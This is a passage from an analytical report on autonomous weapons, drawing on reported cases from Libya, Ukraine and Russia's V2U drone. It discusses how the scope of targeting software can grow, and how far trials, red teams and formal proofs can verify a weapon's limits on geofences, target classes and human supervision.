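The directive requires US commanders to use a weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. Patriot's history shows how a weapon's use can depart from all of these while its hardware stays much the same. Its automatic mode came from a system meant for the edge of space, but in 2003 the Army used that mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

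Exported weapons are harder to keep within their intended use because the buyer's army makes its own rules. The best-known dispute is about the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using it against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, it reportedly attacked without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but STM says a human operator performs the strike.

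A drone without a data connection could still be semi-autonomous, because it doesn't need one to home in on a vehicle its operator marked earlier. To tell whether the drone selected the target itself, investigators would need the settings or the logs from a particular attack, and neither seems to be public. Libya is therefore weak evidence that a machine chose whom to kill, and better evidence that outsiders may be unable to find out, even when the maker's instructions are public.

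### Jamming and the last stretch in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have moved toward more autonomy, mainly because jamming tends to cut a drone's link to its pilot near the target. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch by itself.

*LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, an article on the news site Censor.net, describes a guidance system added to a Ukrainian interceptor drone. The system highlights a target at up to about 2 kilometres, depending on the weather. Once the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, the interceptor flies to it on its own, though the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the drone. The article adds that the system did not raise the drone's final price, so buyers would not save money by leaving it off.

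CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the fullest figures. According to the study, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are fairly consistent, since one hit takes an average of 6.7 drones at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. But they don't independently confirm each other, because the study relies on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom want to sell or receive such drones. The study also defines a hit as an impact within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen point.

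Even if the true gain is half as large, it explains why armies want this so badly. But the gain comes from steering, and the figures don't measure how well a drone would choose between a tank and a bus.

The technology was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art, an online publication that covers the drone war, reports that short-range attack drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by the Russians, in which a Ukrainian drone locks on to its target and continues after the signal drops.

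A soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, said that Russia had done better with a simpler idea, connecting drones to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

Jamming doesn't force an army to let its weapons decide more, because an operator can control a drone through a cable until impact. But each cabled drone needs its own operator, and Ukraine is short of people. An army that wants one person to launch many drones under heavy jamming has few options except autonomy.

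Most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance seem to remain semi-autonomous by the American definition, because a person still picks the target. KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, wrote in March that AI in the Ukrainian market was "still mainly human-in-the-loop". But the drones can now fly on their own for longer. CSIS reports that the range at which they recognise targets grew from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and locks on at the edge of that range used to spend 10 seconds on its own and now spends about 33, or as many as 67. This leaves more time for the scene to change after a person has picked the target, for example if a family comes out of a nearby house.

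Ukrainian firms sell autonomy as a module, a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera, which fits many kinds of drone. A module that recognises vehicles well enough to help a pilot aim already has much of what it needs to search for vehicles on its own. Engineers may need only an update to add the rest, and no one outside the unit can see that update.

### Russia's V2U

Russia may already have taken that step. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said the key feature of a new Russian strike drone, the V2U, was "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor that many firms use to run AI on board.

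Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* summarises what was known at the time about the V2U, which carries a 3-kilogram warhead and has a range of about 80 kilometres with an electric motor. Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian who reports on drones on Telegram, estimated that it flew 30 to 50 sorties a day across three parts of the front in May 2025. He also described seven V2Us that circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then reportedly dived at cars and people in the market. Coloured markings on the wings apparently let the drones recognise one another.

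The evidence on whether people control the V2U is contradictory. The 2025 intelligence report said that an operator can fly it by hand over the mobile phone network, and UNITED24 Media adds that the connection relies on a Ukrainian SIM card. In April 2026, CSIS (2026) cited Ukrainian technical analysis of captured V2Us that found no communication parts for operator control, and concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. Both accounts could be true if Russia builds several versions, or removed the link after 2025. A later CSIS paper doesn't resolve this, because it says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

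Captured hardware proves that a drone could run recognition software, but not that the software chose the target in a given attack. Calibre Defence noted in 2025 that nobody knew what the V2U's developers had trained it to hit. If a classifier were trained on the civilian cars that soldiers drive to the front, it would have no good way to distinguish those cars from shoppers' cars at a market.

A Russian attack on July 6, 2026 left better evidence. A small winged drone headed for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its remains killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed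 the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone had no connection to its operator. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found another Jetson Orin and still-readable, unencrypted object-recognition code.

Readable code is much stronger evidence than a list of parts, because it can show what the drone was looking for. The investigators work for one side in the war, so it would help if they let outsiders examine the code. If they are right, the drone probably selected the petrol station, then missed it and killed people. Keeping such drones away from cities would have saved those people, but restricting the target profile wouldn't have.

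CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software so that Russia can't copy it. But encryption would also make it harder to establish after an attack whether a person or a program had chosen the target. A drone without a communications link may also leave no operator's log or video.

IISS (2026), a London research institute, mentions reports that drones carried by the GOGOL-M, a Ukrainian mothership drone, can identify and engage targets autonomously, but it found few confirmed technical details. Based on public evidence, Russia has probably used weapons that pick their own targets and Ukraine may have, but the evidence doesn't show how often.

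### When control software picks the targets

A weapon's scope can also grow without any change to the weapon. Suppose an army has 50 munitions that can only fly to the coordinates they receive. At first an officer picks every target. Later the control software ranks targets and the officer approves the list, and later still the software sends the coordinates directly. A review of the munitions alone would find nothing new, because they have not changed. But the army now has an autonomous system with 50 warheads, and a single update to the software's priorities would redirect all of them on the same day.

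CSIS therefore wants to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the directive's definition depends on what the human does, not on what the system is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can therefore "select and engage" in the directive's sense once nobody has to approve its choices. If the definition leaves this software out, CSIS argues, testing and accountability would not cover the software that makes the choice. It adds that NSPM-11 already calls for AI systems themselves to be controllable.

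Ukraine's forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and coordinate them through a system called Delta. Russia is building an equivalent. A single drone strike still typically takes three to six people, so both armies have a strong incentive to hand more of the work to software.

The 2026 war with Iran supports the same conclusion, though published accounts describe AI that helped with targeting rather than weapons that chose their own targets. Just Security says that AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired. Small Wars Journal says that under current American concepts a human keeps the final decision. Those concepts describe how US forces are supposed to work, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked a particular list of targets.

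One objection to the CSIS proposal is that it is too broad. CSIS says the directive would then apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that sorts satellite pictures or routes ammunition. Sari objects that the Geneva characterisation might cover software that merely contributes to an attack, and this objection applies at least as strongly to the CSIS proposal.

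Another objection draws on Wood and colleagues, who argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't carry over to another. Software that recommends targets causes trouble mostly through its users, who may trust it too much or feel pushed to act. A seeker's problems are in its sensors and classifier. Tests designed for a seeker would miss most of what can go wrong in a headquarters, so putting both in one category could produce reviews that suit neither.

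It is also hard to say when such software becomes a weapon. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew one application at a time. No point in that history corresponds to the start of formal development, which is when the directive requires the first review.

CSIS is right about the gap, since an army could avoid the review by moving target selection from the munition to a server. The narrow version of its proposal seems best. Software should count as part of an autonomous weapon when it can send a target to a munition without a person approving that target, and a setting that allows this should itself need approval. Software that only recommends targets would need separate rules, as the House draft of the defence bill proposes. The weakness of the narrow version is that an officer who approves 50 targets in a minute would technically satisfy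 it.

### Pressure to field quickly

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to adopt autonomous weapons faster. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander, intended to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). He wants operators and entrepreneurs to work together in fast cycles of adaptation, with decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to CSIS, the unit it considered most likely to form the core of such a command began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion.

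Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable:

| Date | What the Pentagon plans to do |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's authorities |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
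| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. A separate memo in November targeted slow approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

These deadlines are for setting up a headquarters, not for approving weapons, and the published timetable doesn't loosen the directive. There is also a safety argument for speed, because soldiers can die for lack of working drones. The concern is who will judge whether an update is substantial. If one command buys, updates and fights with the weapons, it will also see most of the evidence that an update has gone too far, but reporting that evidence would slow the work it was set up to speed up.

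The 2023 text is also slightly out of date here. It applies to every combatant command, but it requires only the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. A revision should give the new command the same duty, and preferably let someone outside that command decide which updates need a review.

### Updates that tighten limits

Freezing a weapon's software would be a poor way to keep its scope narrow. Enemies change their camouflage and decoys, so a classifier that nobody retrains gets worse at telling targets from other things. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images so that they can retrain them quickly. Some updates also make a weapon safer. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. An update limiting them to the types Iraq was known to have might have saved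 the two men in the British Tornado.

Under the directive, before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that its developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Tests of any system with AI must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Even a repair needs some retesting, but requiring two years of paperwork before anyone may fix a known fault would also be dangerous.

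It would make sense to quickly release updates that only remove possible engagements, and to hold those that add any for review. For explicit settings, the two kinds are easy to tell apart. A smaller geofence inside the old one, a shorter time window or a lower cap on attacks can only shrink the decision scope, and a computer can check this quickly.

Retraining a classifier can remove some targets and add others. A version retrained to stop flagging buses may start flagging fire engines, which the old version didn't flag. Developers can guarantee that the target profile includes nothing the approved version excluded by keeping that version on board and letting the munition attack only if both versions recognise a target. But the munition would then also ignore a newly camouflaged launcher that only the new version recognises, and in a war, the need to recognise such targets is often the reason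 for the update.

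## What tests and proofs can show about a limit

Officials who approve a weapon, or an update to one, need evidence that its limits will hold. They can get it from repeated trials, from testers who try to break the limits, or from mathematical proof. Each supports a different kind of claim. For example, a weapon that does extremely well in ordinary trials may still be easy for an enemy to fool.

### How many clean trials are enough

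Suppose a munition breaks a limit with probability *p* each time a situation puts that limit to the test. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to rule out every value of *p* that would make such a clean run unlikely, and they usually count anything below 5% as unlikely. So they solve

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The exact answer, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives for small medical trials, is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). There is also a simpler version. When *p* is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *np* must be about 3 and

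*p ≈ 3/n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a munition fails less than once in 10,000 times, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were one in 10,000 or worse, at most 5% of test programmes this long would finish without a failure.

One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have a new version of the weapon, and strictly speaking the trial count restarts from zero.

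At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights take just over four years. Yet one failure in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard for a cheap weapon. Ukraine's forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and at that failure rate, 300,000 uses a month would mean 30 broken limits.

Testers also have to be careful about what they count as a trial. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions apply to weapons tests. A flight that never comes near the boundary does not test a geofence. If only one flight in 20 does, 30,000 flights contain 1,500 trials of the geofence, which put the failure rate below one in 500. Similarly, 30,000 video frames of the same 30 buses are much closer to 30 trials than to 30,000.

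Testing a limit on target classes takes an especially large number of test cases. In the earlier example, with one rocket launcher among about 1,000 other objects, 95% of engagements would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged at most one in 20,000 of those other objects. To show that, testers would have to present it with 60,000 different lorries, buses and tractors and get no false alarms.

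### Simulation

A computer can run 30,000 simulated missions overnight, which is useful when engineers understand the physics. NASA's Safeguard, the independent geofence device with three nested boundaries, has to predict how far a drone will travel after losing power. In *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst used a simulator for this because physical tests would have meant crashing hundreds of real drones.

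But simulated missions without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. Some real missions will contain something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, and testers can measure how often only by flying real missions. The 3/n rule applies to those too. If testers find no such omission or error in 300 real flights, up to 1% of real flights could still contain one, even after ten million simulated missions.

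Engineers can sometimes close this gap with an argument from physics, since a falling drone obeys well-known equations. The argument is much weaker for a simulated street, because nobody knows everything a classifier might mistake for a launcher. A simulator for the Phalanx gun would certainly have included incoming missiles, but its designers might not have thought to include a friendly battleship's chaff drifting down between two ships.

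### Very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. It uses a standard like those for airliners, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard averages one failure in 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

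They then considered and rejected two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one real program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the majority output. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

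Testing also can't show that versions fail independently when failure rates are low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred-year test would probably still produce no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

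The exception is a system that rarely has to do anything and that testers can check quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. A counter that tracks a weapon's own attacks comes fairly close to this. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also have to determine whether each answer was correct. A computer can check a counter's answers, but somebody has to know what the vehicle in a blurred picture was to check whether a system identified it correctly.

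Nobody demands a one-in-a-billion failure rate from a loitering munition, so the argument is less damaging for weapons than for airliners. But it still means that testing can't support some claims that sound reasonable. The earlier munition with three independent safeguards should fail only once in a million dangerous moments, but showing this by testing the whole munition would take three million such moments. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability can be justified scientifically.

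Frequent updates make this worse, because 30,000 clean trials of last month's classifier don't count as trials of this month's version. A weapon that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to test. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armed forces require before fielding them.

### The average and the worst case

A failure rate from testing is an average over whatever conditions the testers included. If *f(c)* is the failure rate under condition *c*, and *P(c)* is the share of trials that took place under that condition, then

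*average failure rate = the sum of P(c) × f(c) over all conditions*

*worst-case failure rate = the largest f(c) for any condition*

In peacetime the average accident rate is often the right number to use, because accidents come from conditions such as weather and traffic. An enemy tries to cause accidents, which can push the rate toward the worst case.

Suppose a classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher half the time under one combination of paint and light, and never otherwise. If one bus in 100,000 shows that combination, the average error rate is one in 200,000. A test with 30,000 buses would have about an 86% chance of finding no errors, and the testers would then correctly report an average error rate below one in 10,000. An enemy who discovered the combination could reproduce it at will, and the classifier would mistake half of those buses for launchers.

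The gap between the two quantities is large in real classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several networks that classify small pictures. One network was right on 83.5% of its test pictures. A verification tool then checked whether an adversary could make it wrong by changing each colour value in a picture by at most 2/255 of its range, which people would hardly notice. The tool proved that the network stayed right for only 66.0% of the pictures, and it ran out of time on another 6.6%. A similar network, tested against changes up to four times as large, was right on 57.2% of the unchanged pictures and provably stayed right on 35.5%. Researchers had trained these networks to resist such changes, so ordinary ones would probably do worse.

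Even without an enemy, a system's average accuracy in one place may not hold in another. In the same competition, a network trained on German traffic signs recognised 96% of German test signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had left out the kinds of sign that don't exist in Germany.

### When a red team finds nothing

A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so no statistics are needed. In the DARPA trial, for example, all eight marines got past the robot.

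A red team that fails proves much less than one that succeeds. If all eight marines had failed, the trial would have shown only that eight ideas didn't work. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because it assumes that trials are a random sample of the conditions the weapon will face, and a red team tries only what a few people thought of in the time they had. An enemy may have years and thousands of soldiers to come up with other ideas, and captured weapons to test them on.

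Automated attacks have the same weakness. VNN-COMP includes a set of test problems, called SoundnessBench, in which researchers planted inputs that make a network break its rule but that standard attack programs have trouble finding. A tester who ran only those programs might well report that the network was safe.

A similar method could make red-team tests more informative. Developers could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the weapon's software without telling the team. If the team finds only four, its failure to find any real weaknesses is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all ten would make that evidence better, though the real weaknesses may be subtler, since the developers missed them. A report that a weapon "passed" red-team testing is hard to interpret unless it describes how long the team had and how much the team knew about the software.

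### What NASA proved about a geofence

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the worst one, which no number of trials can do. Geofences are well suited to proof because "inside the boundary" has an exact meaning. NASA's open-source package *PolyCARP* handles this kind of geometry. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, presents a version of PolyCARP's inside-or-outside test with a computer-checked proof.

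The test treats the drone's position as the centre of a map, with one axis running north to south and another east to west. It goes around the boundary edge by edge and counts the axes each edge crosses, adding for anticlockwise crossings and subtracting for clockwise ones. If the boundary is a square around the drone, with one corner in each quarter of the map, the four edges each cross one axis in the same direction and the total is 4 or −4. If the square lies off to one side, any clockwise and anticlockwise crossings cancel out and the total is 0. The drone is outside the boundary exactly when the total is 0.

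This is simple in theory, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Moscato and colleagues give an example in which a point lies just outside an edge, at 2.0000000000000002 instead of 2, and an ordinary program wrongly places it inside. That error is harmless by itself, because it is far smaller than any error in the drone's position. But rounding can also produce a wrong count for a single edge when the drone is far from it. Researchers suspect that such errors cancel out over the whole boundary, but Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof.

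Random testing would be very unlikely to find these cases, because it hardly ever picks points that differ from an edge only in the sixteenth decimal place. Dill and colleagues checked the Safeguard device's own boundary functions with a million random points, and every answer was right. By the 3/n rule, this puts the error rate for random points around those boundaries below about three in a million.

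Moscato and colleagues therefore changed the program. Whenever the new version compares a number with zero, it checks that the number is further from zero than the largest possible rounding error. If it isn't, the program returns a warning instead of an answer. They then proved that any answer the program gives is the one exact arithmetic would give. The proof covers every position and every boundary within the stated range of numbers, so there is no need to test the program on 30,000 polygons.

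The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The position is true. The program takes it as given.
- The boundary is the one that the commander meant, and its edges don't cross one another.
- A total of 0 really does mean "outside". NASA researchers had proved this method equivalent to another one, but deriving it from a basic definition of "inside" would have needed some difficult topology, so Moscato and colleagues assumed it.
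- The compiler and the processor carry out the program as written.

The third assumption would worry few engineers, but the first is more serious. If an enemy spoofs a munition's navigation, or drift builds up over a long flight, its computed position can be wrong by 2 kilometres. The munition could then fly over a town while every step of the proof remained correct, because the theorem only relates the computed position to a polygon.

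Dill and colleagues divide the device into a positioning system, a database of boundaries, the software that detects violations and a mechanism that ends the flight. They make clear that formal proof covers only functions in the detection software. The rest depends on aviation standards for data, a second source of position and tests, and wind can still carry a falling drone further than the device predicted. The device sensibly signals a violation unless it has enough information to establish that the drone is complying, which reduces the damage from gaps in this evidence.

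A proof that depends on assumptions is still very useful, because it shows what needs testing. Once the geometry is proved, testers can use all their flights to test jamming, spoofing, wind and incorrectly entered boundaries.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks. A typical network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verification tool takes a range for each input and a rule for the output, then tries either to prove that no combination of inputs within those ranges breaks the rule or to find one that does.

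Most tools start by computing the lowest and highest values each neuron could have. These bounds are often too loose. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the separate ranges would put it between −1 and 1. The tool can get tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, a number with 91 digits, so a tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

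Verification tools have become quite good at proving that a rule holds or finding an input that breaks it. In the July 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the rule in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182. Vibecheck came second. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of the program, so verification tools may improve quickly.

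The problems are still small compared with what a weapon would need:

| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 300 neurons, five inputs | Rules about the advice over ranges of flight conditions |
| MetaRoom, which recognises indoor objects | Up to 7.4 million parameters | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
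| A simplified YOLO object detector | Pictures 52 pixels on a side | At least one box still finds the object after small changes to the picture |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million parameters | The answer stays the same after changes to one pixel, or tiny changes to many |

The proof for MetaRoom covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A munition flying at 30 metres per second moves that far in about a third of a microsecond, so a proof about so small a movement covers almost none of an attack.

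The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted the answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked the required evidence. One early-stage tool gave 955, the fourth-place tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. The researchers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. An official who receives a "verified" classifier should ask which tool verified it and whether a second tool agreed.

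### Why nobody can prove "this is a tank"

The main obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and larger networks and faster tools won't change that. A page of geometry defines "inside" for a geofence, but to define "tank" for a classifier, somebody would have to write down which combinations of pixel values show one, from every angle, in every season, with or without a cage welded on top. That definition would itself be a perfect tank detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

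So researchers instead take a picture that a person has labelled "tank" and prove that the network's answer doesn't change when the pixels change slightly. This guarantees protection against one kind of trick, but it depends on the person's label and covers only pictures almost identical to that one. If a munition's camera turns by ten degrees, most pixels change by far more than the proof allows. A tool could also soundly prove that a network calls a certain bus a tank after every small change to the picture, even though that answer is wrong.

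One partial way around this is to describe the changes in physical terms. In a set of VNN-COMP problems, a second network generates road pictures from five numbers, one of which is the distance to a vehicle ahead. The tool checks whether the distance that the first network estimates from the picture matches the distance that went in. This gives an exact result about distance, which is much closer to what an engineer cares about than one about pixels. But it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that real roads look like those pictures.

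Limits on targets are easier to verify when the profile uses measured quantities. Engineers can prove that software obeys a rule such as "Never fire at an object slower than 200 metres per second" because the rule is exact and numerical. The radar may still measure the speed wrongly, just as a geofence may receive a wrong position. Easier verification is another advantage of old defences such as Phalanx over weapons that recognise vehicles by their appearance.

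### Ranking the limits

The limits on a weapon differ a great deal in how much anyone can verify. From easiest to hardest, they are:

| Limit | What proof or inspection can settle | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks and counters | Almost everything, since the software only counts | Broken or altered hardware |
| Geofences | Whether a given position is inside a given boundary | Whether the position and the boundary are right |
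| Target classes | Exact rules about speed or signals, and small changes to particular pictures | What else fits the profile, above all for pictures |
| Human supervision | Whether a stop command cuts off the weapon, if the circuit is simple | Whether a person will notice, understand and act in time |

Limits in the same row can be easier or harder to verify, depending on their design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it from the start. A time limit is easy to verify if it runs in a separate timer with a few dozen lines of code, but may not be if it is part of a large program that also steers the weapon. This is also a good reason to keep run-time monitors simple.

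Human supervision comes last partly because nobody can write an exact specification for a person, and partly because trials of people are hard to make realistic. To show that crews miss fewer than one wrong target in 1,000, testers would need to present about 3,000 wrong targets without the crews missing any. If the targets appear every hour, the crews will learn to expect them and stay alert, but if they appear every few months, as they might in real service, the trial will outlast the crews' careers. The results also apply only to the people who took part, and armies replace their crews every few years.

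A limit that is easier to verify isn't necessarily more useful. A time limit enforced by a clock is easy to verify, but a clock can't detect a school bus. A supervisor might notice the bus, but no test can establish how often supervisors would. A commander who relies on a supervisor for something important is relying on the least verifiable limit, and so has more reason to add a short time window or a small area as well.

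### Whether matching a human is enough

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that all this is too much to require. Soldiers misidentify targets too, and nobody requires them to complete 30,000 trials without an error before they go to war. On this view, a weapon needs only to be as reliable as the people it replaces, and if those people are less reliable than the weapon, requiring more could lead to more deaths.

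The principle seems right, but it requires a comparison that is harder to carry out than it sounds.

A fair comparison would put people and weapons through the same situations, with the same mix of targets and civilians, the same time pressure and the same enemy tricks. Testers would have to count wrong attacks and missed targets separately for both. They would also have to count how often people correctly held fire, because a list of wartime mistakes doesn't show how many chances there were to make one.

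Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients would fall ill even without the drug being tested. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver trouble, the 3/n rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size to tell whether the number of cases among treated patients was higher than normal.

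Comparing a weapon's error rate with people's also requires many test decisions. Suppose people attack the wrong thing in 1% of their decisions and a weapon does so in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 decisions from each. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, they need about 23,500 from each.

War records rarely come close to this. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. The record also can't serve as a baseline for either humans or machines, because crews and computers produced those two mistakes together.

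The result would depend heavily on which human alternative testers chose. A munition that checks for a vehicle before striking could easily do better than an ordinary artillery shell, even with a mediocre classifier. A drone pilot who watches a truck for ten minutes before attacking is much harder to outperform. Under heavy jamming, the pilot may not be available, and the real alternative might be the shell or no attack at all.

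A weapon with the same average error rate as people would not be equivalent to them, because munitions with the same software tend to make the same mistake, while tired pilots make somewhat different ones. A trick that fools one munition will probably fool all of them until somebody updates the software, whereas an enemy who learns how to fool one pilot has to start again with the next. The comparison therefore has to include the worst case as well as the average, with red teams trying equally hard to deceive the weapons and the people.

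## How armed forces test these weapons in practice

The US Department of Defense tests weapons in three stages. In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams look for faults while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange. Once the weapon is in service, the military monitors it and retests it after changes. The department requires all three stages for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how it buys them or whether its central testing office oversees them. Most other armed forces publish much less about their methods.

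### Developmental testing

The most detailed advice on this stage is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which recommends methods but doesn't require them. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or impossible to test. Testers can check whether a weapon stays inside a given polygon, but to test "avoid civilian vehicles" they need a list of those vehicles and a limit on how often the weapon may misidentify one.

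System-Theoretic Process Analysis is one recommended method for finding dangerous situations before anything flies. Analysts diagram who controls what, then ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. For a munition's abort command, they might find that a lost link could block the command, an abort could drop the munition on a village, an abort could come when the munition is too low to pull up, or the pull-up could end too soon.

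The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which a team used this method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within safe flight conditions was inadequate, some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human might have been unsafe. The case shows that a limit can pass the usual checks and still be inadequate. One case is too few to tell how often the method helps, and its results depend a good deal on the analysts' skill.

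The guidebook also recommends that testers play the enemy, but warns that their assumptions about enemy behaviour may be wrong. It advises developers to write down, before deployment, how much risk is tolerable and what range of behaviour is acceptable. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. If the Pentagon has set such thresholds, they don't seem to be public.

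### Operational testing

The rules for the next stage are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Probably the most useful one is that testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Developers may train a classifier on one set of pictures, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. If they try 50 versions on the same pictures and submit the best one, part of its high score will be luck, and testing it on new pictures will reveal that. The independent set must include conditions that the training data lacked, and it should grow over time.

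Live-fire testing traditionally means firing real munitions to find out how much damage a weapon does and how much it can survive. For systems with AI, the manual adds attacks on the software, such as corrupting its training data, deceiving it or probing it for information. It also requires testers to find out whether users can predict what the weapon will do, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. This requirement is sensible because human supervision is the hardest limit to verify.

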